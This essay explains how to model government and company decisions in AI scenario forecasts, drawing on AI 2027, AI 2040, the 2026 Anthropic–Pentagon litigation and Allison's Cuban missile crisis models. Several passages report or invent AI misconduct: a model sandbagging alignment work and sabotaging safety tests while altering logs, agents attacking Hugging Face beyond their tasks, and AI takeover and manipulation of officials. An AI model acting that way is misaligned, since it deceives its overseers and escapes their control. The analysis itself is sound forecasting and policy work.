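# How to Model Institutional Decision-Making Credibly in AI Scenario Forecasting

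## What an AI scenario is and where institutions enter it

An AI scenario is a detailed account of one way artificial intelligence could develop. It usually starts in the present and moves forward by months or years, covering what AI systems become able to do and how companies, governments and the public respond. People write scenarios to forecast, to recommend a policy or to explore several futures side by side. The practice is older than AI. Armed forces game out possible wars, and energy and pandemic planners also write scenarios.

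In almost every AI scenario, institutions have to make decisions, such as whether a company shuts down a dangerous model or whether a president accepts a treaty. The rest of the story depends on these decisions, and critics often single them out as the least realistic part.

### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking, and AI scenarios include examples of each.

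The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its own research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people keep control. *AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it is not a recommendation.

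A scenario can also be a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan and predicts only what would follow from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that the story assumes the government follows the project's advice.

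Explorative scenarios mostly come in sets of contrasting futures. An author picks a few uncertain features of the world, gives each several possible values, and asks how a policy would fare under various combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes the method, calls these features strategic parameters. The economist Anton Korinek used a single parameter, the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human tasks), and got three futures: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters with a total of 47 values, which allow 15,116,544 combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios with the help of expert forecasts and a computer method. The British government has also published a set of scenarios.

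Institutions enter each kind of scenario differently. In *AI 2027*, companies and governments make dated choices, every one of which had to be guessed. *AI 2040* assumes the decisive choice and works out the consequences. The set by Kilian and colleagues takes international governance and the degree of coordination between AI companies as given conditions, so it doesn't have to explain how a government arrived at any of them.

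These categories overlap a little. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast, has two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending as what seemed most plausible to them, and the "slowdown" ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore a forecast conditional on things going well.

### Capability and choice

Work on *AI 2027* took more than a year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the first draft dated from early 2024. The authors wrote one period at a time, starting with the one up to mid-2025 and asking each time what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, structured games in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding situation, and on comments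 from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

A scenario that always follows the most likely next step will leave out events that are unlikely in any one month but may be likely over the whole period. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. Lifland and his co-authors tried to allow for this, but he thinks they probably did not go far enough. The omission is serious when modelling institutions, since a leak or an accident may be what forces a government to decide at all.

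An AI scenario has two parts. The first is a path of AI capability, which covers how much computing power companies have, how good their models get, and how much those models speed up research. The second is a chain of institutional choices. Each affects the other, because the pace of AI progress determines how many weeks a committee has to decide, and the committee's decision may change that pace.

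Scenario writers usually apply models and data to the technology rather than to institutions. *AI 2027* has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the climb from automated research to superintelligence), AI goals and security. None is about how a government decides. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, credited the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. The main text also gives figures for the technology. It puts the training of OpenBrain's model Agent-1 at 4 × 10²⁷ computing operations, against 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and has AI speeding up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 per cent in early 2026. The story divides on a committee vote, and for that Kokotajlo and colleagues had exercises, expert comments and their own judgement.

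The contrast is a matter of degree. Lifland told AXRP that the compute forecast came early and went straight into the story, but the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late and mainly explained reasoning the team had already used. Moving the date by a year would have meant too much rewriting. *AI 2040* covers institutions in considerably more depth, with supplements on verification, covert AI projects and the possible decline of the deal. Even so, Kokotajlo told Lawfare weeks after publication that he possibly regretted having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China, because serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first.

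A very large judgement about institutions can take up only one line. Alexander came away from the project thinking that if AI advanced that fast, neither legislation nor a public campaign would arrive in time, which would leave safety to company insiders. He adds in a parenthesis on Astral Codex Ten that the national security agencies could object, but that it "doesn't seem like the sort of thing they would do". That may be right, but it depends heavily on how fast AI advances. Lifland's own median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten, a period that would include at least two presidential elections.

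Trying to write the choices down at least exposes the difficulty. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while on a slowdown ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to make the AI safe, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The AI Futures Project now recommends that anyone with a policy proposal try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds, and see where the story stops being plausible. It calls this exercise scenario scrutiny.

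### The parts of a decision point

A decision point is a moment in a scenario where an institution makes a choice that the rest of the story depends on. The clearest one in *AI 2027* comes in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4, the company's strongest internal model, is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks (research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), as though Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the White House expands an existing contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees.

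The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring. In the racing branch, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on.

A complete account of such a moment covers who decides, what triggers the decision, what the deciders know, which options they have, what procedure and legal authority apply, how long it takes, who can block it, and who carries it out. Kokotajlo and colleagues supply most of these for the October vote, including some that writers tend to skip. OpenBrain's employees act as a veto player, a person or body that must agree before policy can change. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when they protest. Company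 leadership carries out the committee's decision with quick fixes that make the warning signs go away but leave the problem in place. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not specify whether the President, Congress or a court could overturn the committee.

### The halt example

The following case is invented. It borrows its trigger from *AI 2027* and moves the decision into the US government.

An American company leads the field. Its strongest model runs only inside the company, where thousands of copies write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The company's safety team discovers that the model has been sabotaging safety tests by doing badly on purpose and altering some of the logs. The team can reproduce the sabotage but cannot explain it, and does not know when it began. The head of safety wants all work on the model to stop. The chief executive wants to retrain it and watch it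 more closely while work continues, because an American rival is about three months behind and a Chinese developer about six. The board backs the chief executive, though not unanimously. The company then informs the White House, knowing that a newspaper already has the safety team's memo. The President must decide whether to order the company to stop work on the model.

| Part | What the case fixes | What it leaves open |
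|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The President, after a meeting of the national security adviser, the Commerce, Defense and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies | Whether the President weighs the options or approves what the meeting agreed |
| What sets it off | The company's report, with a newspaper story due within days | Whether officials would act without the story |
| What they know | The company's logs and an intelligence estimate of Chinese progress | Whether anyone outside the company can check the logs in time |
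| Options | Stop all work; allow testing only; accept the company's plan, with or without inspectors; wait | Whether anyone proposes a joint pause to China |
| Procedure and authority | A meeting of agencies, then a presidential order | Which statute, if any, supports the order |
| Time | The White House wants an answer within a week | How much research the model does in that week |
| Who can block it | The company, by going to court; Congress, by legislating | Which of them would try, and how fast |
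| Who carries it out | The company's engineers, under federal inspection | How an inspector can tell that every copy has stopped |

Events in 2026 came close to the trigger. About a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) says the agents knew this was outside their assigned tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was allowed to investigate one of several such incidents and had six days on the premises. An official in the halt example might have less time.

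### Credibility, plausibility, probability and accuracy

A scenario is plausible if an informed reader finds nothing in it impossible or badly out of character. In the halt example, a president could plausibly order a stop the same night or wait until the end of the week.

Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability. If a story needs ten choices to go a certain way, and each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance of all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3 per cent. Lifland acknowledged this on AXRP. He said the team wanted to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and gave a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that its fictional AI ends up with. Scenario planners have long disagreed about which quality to aim for. Crawford, reviewing the field, reports that its main schools have been divided into those based on plausibility, on preference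 and on probability.

A scenario's accuracy is how closely it matches what later happens. In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, a government decision that was hard to foresee. Kokotajlo and colleagues count that prediction as a success but acknowledge that the scenario got many other things wrong.

A scenario's account of a decision is credible to the extent that readers have good reason to rely on it, which they must judge before the outcome is known. Suppose two writers both have the President order a halt within 48 hours. One names the statute, gives the base rate (how often presidents have moved that fast in comparable past cases) and reports what former officials did when they played through the situation, while the other only asserts the decision. The two forecasts will prove equally accurate, but only the first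 gives a policymaker good reason to rely on it.

### Readers in government

In May 2025, seven weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. He was speaking to the columnist Ross Douthat in The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), and called it the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on the programme. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

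That is close to the October chapter's argument against slowing down. We can't tell from the interview whether Vance got it there, and worry about losing ground to China was common in Washington well before the scenario was published. Some readers concluded from the exchange that the scenario had taught a senior official to fear a pause, while others were struck that he would consider one.

Disclaimers do not seem to stop readers from taking a scenario as advice or as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues used an appendix to explain that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, but critics read the scenario as advice anyway. So many people took the title as a firm date that in November 2025 the team added a note to the front page, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. They also make the distinction harder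 to see by giving advice themselves, as when the same appendix endorses slowing down over racing. In September 2026 Kokotajlo gave a Senate subcommittee both a forecast and a recommendation within five minutes. He put the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent, and urged the government to make them shift computing power away from that research.

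## What AI 2027 assumed about the US government, and what happened

*AI 2027* is unusually specific about what the US government will do, so readers can check its assumptions. Most of the government decisions it describes are set in 2027 and are still in the future. But critics have questioned the assumptions since the scenario appeared, and the Pentagon's public dispute with a leading AI company in 2026 is relevant to several of them.

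### The decisions in order

In the story, federal control over OpenBrain grows out of a single contract. The Department of Defense quietly begins hiring OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues specify an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a type of contract that avoids most of the usual procurement rules. They add that they are not at all confident in this choice and made it to be concrete. Later the government increases its control mostly by adding terms to the contract.

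| Date in the story | What the government decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Defense Department contracts OpenBrain directly | Other Transaction Authority agreement |
| February 2027 | The President considers nationalising OpenBrain and holds off | A staff memo lists the options; technology executives advise against it |
| February 2027 | After China steals a model, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team | Presidential decision |
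| May 2027 | Everyone working on the models needs a security clearance within two months | Contract terms |
| August 2027 | The White House plans to take rival companies' datacentres for OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger | Defense Production Act, held in reserve |
| October 2027 | An Oversight Committee takes charge and votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4 | Contract amendment |
| November 2027, racing ending | The President turns down a pause treaty offered by China | Conversation with OpenBrain's leaders |
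| November 2027, slowdown ending | The President shuts down five rivals' AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain | Defense Production Act, with the companies' consent |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | The President chooses to outrace China | Advice from an AI, from his advisers and from the committee |

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that gives the President some power over private industry for national defence. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the President uses it to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

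The October vote is 6–4 for racing in one ending and 6–4 for slowing down in the other, so whether humans end up in control or dead depends on two of the ten members changing sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not identify those members. They attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the committee's own fears about the AI, but both are also present in the racing ending.

### A fast committee and rivals who do not sue

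In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to a newspaper leak, sets up a committee and gets a decision from it, all in October. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, an online commentary that goes through the story scene by scene, says its author has never seen the White House do this in a month. It suggests a more charitable reading, in which the President privately consults nine people and does what most of them recommend.

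The contract partly answers this. The department and the company can agree to amend it without waiting for Congress, and government staff have been working inside OpenBrain since February. It is harder to believe that such a new committee would have the last word. A president would probably make such a big decision himself, or at least reserve the right to overrule the committee, which is roughly what he does in the commentary's more favorable reading.

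The same author finds the November consolidation "bizarre but explicable". Nationalisation is uncommon in modern American history, and officials who want to beat China might prefer several competing labs, since each is another chance at a breakthrough. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn in a footnote that the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the rival chief executives resisted. In another footnote, they explain that the executives don't resist because they and many of their staff get to join the merged project. In return, the executives file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computing power.

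The scenario's largest exercise of state power therefore depends on five companies agreeing to it, and a single refusal would bring back the legal nightmare. If each company had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. The scenario does not mention their shareholders, who would receive token payments for extremely valuable equipment.

### Congress, courts and voters

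Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The scenario treats the executive branch as basically the only body that could.

Other institutions do appear in the scenario. By July 2027 only 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. In October many legislators, especially in the opposition, call stopping AI their top priority, and Congress issues subpoenas, but these have no effect. In the slowdown ending Congress passes payments for displaced workers, and in the race ending its most powerful members get access to the new AI in December. The courts matter mainly because the committee worries about them before the 2028 election, when it decides to give both parties equal access to its AI. During that campaign the Vice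 President argues that Congress would be much too slow to control the technology, and the public mostly accepts this.

AI 2027 assumes in a footnote that Congress fails, when it could have shown the failure happening. The failure is plausible, since Congress often fails and has only weeks in this scenario. But a hostile Congress has tools that work faster than a new law, such as refusing money or holding up appointments, and AI 2027 never explains why the opposition doesn't use them.

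The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, depicts a more active Congress. After deaths caused by a company's AI set off protests in several states in 2027, Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires AI companies to hand over their models for national security testing and authorises $1.5 billion for safety research.

By mid-2026, the real Congress was drafting AI legislation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a single week in June that included an executive order on advanced AI, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and a proposal from OpenAI for a federal framework. A draft is still far from a law, so this doesn't refute the footnote, but it makes it harder to leave Congress out of the scenario before 2027.

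### A president who follows advice

In the slowdown ending, the President asks Safer-3, OpenBrain's AI, for advice on geopolitics. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* doubts that Washington politicians would trust software this much, or that a president would change his working habits in the middle of a term. An adviser who quietly relies on the AI seems more likely.

In the scene, Safer-3 lays out three strategies (hold back, race, or make a deal with China), and the President picks one after talking to his advisers and the committee. AI has much more influence in the racing ending, where Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within months, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always do what it recommends. No president has had a superhuman adviser, so the past gives little guidance on this.

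The President is easily led well before any AI advises him, though, and usually seems to want whatever his most recent visitor wanted. In February 2027 he drops the idea of nationalisation because technology executives tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In the racing ending, OpenBrain's leaders ask him why he would stop when America is winning, and he nods.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* disputes the decisions themselves. The review calls it "extremely unrealistic" that American officials would be jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory over a nuclear power, because anything that undermines deterrence frightens both sides. This reasonably describes what governments usually want. A particular president might still want victory, but then the scenario writer has to explain why the generals, diplomats and allies around him fail to talk him out of it.

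### Political steps without probabilities

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that Kokotajlo and colleagues give no probabilities for the steps in their story, including its "very specific sets of political choices". He supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5 per cent chance and treats them as independent. The probability of the whole story is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

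That number depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent he assumes and on the steps being independent, but political choices tend to be correlated. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a president puts officials on a company's management committee, and a 20 per cent chance that he consolidates the industry. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 4 per cent. But a president who has done the first is probably much more likely to do the second. If the chance of consolidation is then 60 per cent, the chance of both is 12 per cent.

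Knowing how likely the government is to take control of a leading lab by any route, whether a contract, a new law or an emergency order, is more useful to a policymaker than the probability of one exact path, which they rarely need. A scenario can get the route wrong and still be right about the likelihood of government control.

Marcus is also wrong that cooperation with China "is never even considered". American diplomats in the story study an arms control treaty in August 2027, and the President rejects a Chinese offer in November.

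His basic complaint is still correct. Kokotajlo and colleagues published probability forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coders and warned that AI progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than they depict. They published nothing similar for the committee's vote, the consent of the five rivals or the President's refusal of a treaty. We know they found the racing vote more plausible, but not whether they would have put it at 55 or 95 per cent, so nobody will be able to score that judgement afterwards.

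### Does a captured government answer the critics?

Some readers thought the scenario flattered the government, particularly President Trump and Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo replied that they had misunderstood it. He and his co-authors think even the slowdown ending shows a bumbling government that lobbyists and chief executives capture and push around, and that the racing ending shows this more plainly. He apologised that the text had not made this clear.

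A good deal in the text supports him. Besides the golden eggs, there is a July 2027 episode in which OpenBrain's competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down and fail because the President is already on OpenBrain's side.

But most of the objections are about process, and capture answers only some of those. It explains why the government goes along with OpenBrain, but not how officials staff a committee within weeks or win over five of OpenBrain's competitors in a month, and it has no bearing on what a judge would do. The White House is also much better prepared than you would expect of a bumbling one. By August 2027 it has plans to seize datacentres, bomb China's and deal with a rogue AI, and it has agreed an emergency shutdown system with OpenBrain. A captured government could still plan well, but AI 2027 would then need to explain why the planning makes so little difference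 in October.

### How the authors graded themselves

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first chapters with events. It found that progress on the measures it could quantify was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had predicted. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, and the project did not want that topic to dominate. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

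The grading exercise covers almost no government decisions, mainly because the 2025 chapters contain so few. In one sentence, OpenBrain reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. The graders discussed how good real models had become at hacking and biology but did not address this reassurance.

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the project now estimates that the top American companies are within about two months of each other. With a gap that small, a president who wanted to merge the industry into its leader would first have to choose a leader, and the companies he passed over would have more to lose and more reason to fight the merger.

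In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, this happens between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project gets mid-2028 to mid-2030. The equivalent of the October crisis would then fall around the end of 2029. The President would be whoever wins the 2028 election, and the other officials handling the crisis could all be different too.

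### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as a federal appeals court later described them. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

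The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude's presence in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". The government typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). Three days after Hegseth's determination, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had turned down and expanded its own Pentagon contract.

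Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). One case went to Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic won in California. By early April Judge Lin had blocked the designation challenged in her court. FutureSearch quotes her calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had punished the company for what it said. In late August she ruled the designation unlawful and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

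Anthropic lost in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

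On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also warned that other American firms could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

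The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These are useful evidence, but a proper base rate would also need to count the such rulings that the court let stand. Until the full court acts, the September decision stands.

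### What the scenario got right and wrong

*AI 2027* correctly expected the government to become more involved with the leading companies, but this happened earlier than in the scenario. The scenario has the Pentagon contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026. Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon more than a year before that, while the technology was behind the scenario's schedule, so the 65 per cent figure can't simply be applied to institutions.

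*AI 2027* also predicted that caring about AI safety could become a political liability. In the scenario, some OpenBrain staff who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs in May 2027 over fears that they might become whistleblowers. FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to the scenario's timelines research, sees the same logic in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and finds many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality.

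The resemblance is looser in places. The sympathisers in the story are individuals whose company stays in the government's favour throughout, whereas Anthropic as a company fell out with the Pentagon over what the military could do with its product. FutureSearch also counts the Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act as a match. That threat was against a company that had refused, while in the story the government uses the act to move computing power between companies that have agreed to it.

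*AI 2027* does not depict an open fight between the government and a leading AI company. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps the White House happy because it believes the White House could stop it. In reality, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, then sued, and kept developing models. The Pentagon could stop using Claude and forbid its contractors to use it on defence work, but neither power let it stop Anthropic's research.

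The outcome falls somewhere between the footnote about the courts and the view of its critics, because the executive met real resistance but still got much of what it wanted. Judge Lin blocked one designation within about five weeks, so at least one court was not too slow. She wasn't deferential either, though the majority in Washington largely was. Her ruling did not get Claude back into the Pentagon, which could rely on the other designation.

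The dispute also shows that the government can make a decision much faster than it can carry it out. Hegseth went from a first demand to a formal determination in seven days, which makes a committee set up within a month look less far-fetched. But the 180 days ran out on 2 September, and nine days later the department was still moving its classified work off Claude and hoped to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This was one department replacing one supplier's software, whereas in the slowdown ending the government shuts down five companies' AGI projects and transfers most of their computing power to a sixth within November.

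The administration's public statements were not always consistent either. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban in early September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In *AI 2027*, the White House has doubts and factions, but its departments follow its decisions once they are made.

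The episode also tests Kokotajlo's picture of a captured government. OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon fit it fairly well, since the company gave the department what it asked for and won more business, although it isn't obvious whether the company captured the government or the government captured the company. Anthropic's experience doesn't fit. This is one case under one president, and it concerned how the military uses AI, not whether an AI was dangerous. Still, it shows that a scenario can't simply assume a friendly relationship between Washington and the leading company.

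### The forecast of a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder prediction in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

A scorecard drawn up two years later graded eight of his main predictions: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to call. The government project is one of the open ones. By mid-2026 the national security agencies were more involved with AI, but there was no project, and the deadline had not passed. The three predictions on track concern what models can do, how fast computing power and algorithms improve, and how much companies invest. The *AI 2027* forecasts that have held up best so far are also about technology and money.

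Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to fall behind and American companies to keep a lasting lead through secret algorithms, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. If rivals can catch up that quickly, locking a lab's secrets inside a government programme would protect its lead for only a few months, so officials have less reason to attempt something so costly. They might still want such a programme to control the technology at home.

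Specialists disagree about how likely a centralized AGI project is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes the disagreement without taking a side and proposes seven ways to make such a project safer if one happens. The events of 2026 can support either view. A threat under the Defense Production Act is the kind of compulsion a national project might need, but the Pentagon ended up expelling a leading developer that such a project would have tried to absorb.

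### Errors that recur

The most common error is to treat the government as a single actor. In *AI 2027*, the President and a small circle around him represent the whole state, and Aschenbrenner's project depends on the agencies, Congress and the companies all supporting one programme. *AI 2040* goes further by assuming that the government takes its authors' advice. But in 2026 two courts disagreed about one company, and two members of the same cabinet seem to have disagreed about it too.

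Scenario writers also tend to assume that whoever stands to lose from a decision will consent to it. In *AI 2027*, the five rivals give up their computing power without a lawsuit, while Anthropic went to court over a far smaller loss. A related mistake is to assume that power over one thing extends to another. A contract lets the government set conditions on what it buys, but in *AI 2027* amendments expand the contract until a committee created under it decides whether OpenBrain may use its own model.

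Scenarios can get timing wrong in both directions. Officials can decide faster than sceptics expect, particularly when one person has the authority, and then take far longer to carry out the decision than a scenario allows for.

In the halt example, a writer with these habits would have the President issue the halt order within a week and the company's engineers switch off the model the next day. Judging by 2026, the order might well come that fast. The company would then sue, perhaps in more than one court, and a judge might block the order within weeks. The Commerce and Defense Departments could disagree in public about whether the order was wise. The American rival three months behind would offer to take over the company's government work. If the President's lawyers had based the order on his power over federal purchasing, the government would stop buying from the company, but thousands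 of copies of the model would continue their research.

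## Who decides: one rational actor, organisational routine or internal bargaining

Treating a government as one person is sometimes a reasonable shortcut, but it can also ruin the forecast. The best-known account of the alternatives is by the political scientist Graham Allison, who set out three models of government decisions in a 1969 article and the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*, and applied each to the Cuban missile crisis.

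In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, known as the ExCom, who spent a week comparing responses that ranged from doing nothing to invading. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles. Allison explained the choice of a blockade in three ways, each with a different assumption about who was deciding.

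### Three explanations of one blockade

The rational actor model treats the government as a unitary actor, as if it were one person with one set of goals. The government makes a single estimate of each available option's consequences and picks the option that best serves those goals. On this account, the US chose the blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike. The blockade also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and meant that any fighting would start in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger.

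In the organisational process model, a government is a loose collection of organisations, each with its own procedures. The model's inputs are these organisations' existing plans, their equipment and the information they routinely collect. Leaders can choose only what the organisations already know how to do, so the best forecast is that an organisation will behave tomorrow as it does today, with small changes.

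Allison's best evidence for this concerns the air strike. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a much larger attack, and its manuals listed the missiles as mobile, which seemed to call for heavy bombing. It proposed some 500 sorties against about 40 known sites and would not guarantee success. Officials did not establish until the second week that moving a missile took six days, and by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

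The governmental politics model treats a decision as the result of bargaining among senior officials. The outcome depends on who is involved, what each has at stake, how much power each has and the channel through which the decision passes. It may be something none of them proposed. In Allison's account, the air strike lost because Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the President's brother Robert Kennedy and his counsel Theodore Sorensen all opposed it, and the President trusted these three more than he trusted most of its supporters. Robert Kennedy compared the strike to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

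Allison also wanted to improve forecasts. In the mid-1950s, American analysts who treated the Soviet Union as a single actor expected it to build a large bomber fleet quickly, and it didn't. Allison pointed out that the Soviet air force was a weak service and that the fleet would have required a big shift in military budgets. He made that argument in hindsight, but in 1968 he tried to forecast when North Vietnam would surrender. He predicted that it would do so when its leadership changed, rather than when its existing leaders changed their minds. North Vietnam went on to win the war, which illustrates that knowing more about who decides doesn't help a forecaster who asks about the wrong decision.

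### What the critics took apart

Critics objected most to the picture of a president haggling with his own staff. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that the President picks most of the players, sets the rules and decides whose advice he hears. During the crisis Kennedy overruled the ExCom when it wanted to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss, and found two possible reasons. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or they may know things he doesn't. Bendor and Hammond saw little vote-trading or leaking in the ExCom, and thought the blockade was simply what Kennedy and his closest aides preferred.

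Allison's model is associated with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' views follow from their jobs. Krasner showed that this often fails for top officials. As Defense Secretary, McNamara was far more cautious than his generals, and in 1966 and 1967 he urged diplomacy over Vietnam while the Secretary of State defended the military. A scenario writer who makes the Defense Secretary a hawk because of the job title is therefore guessing.

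Bendor and Hammond also distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. In the halt example, an official who doubts that the sabotage is real may change sides after an independent test, but one who believes it is real and cares more about China probably won't. The two might make the same speech in the meeting, so a writer has to decide whether a belief or a goal explains the speaker's position.

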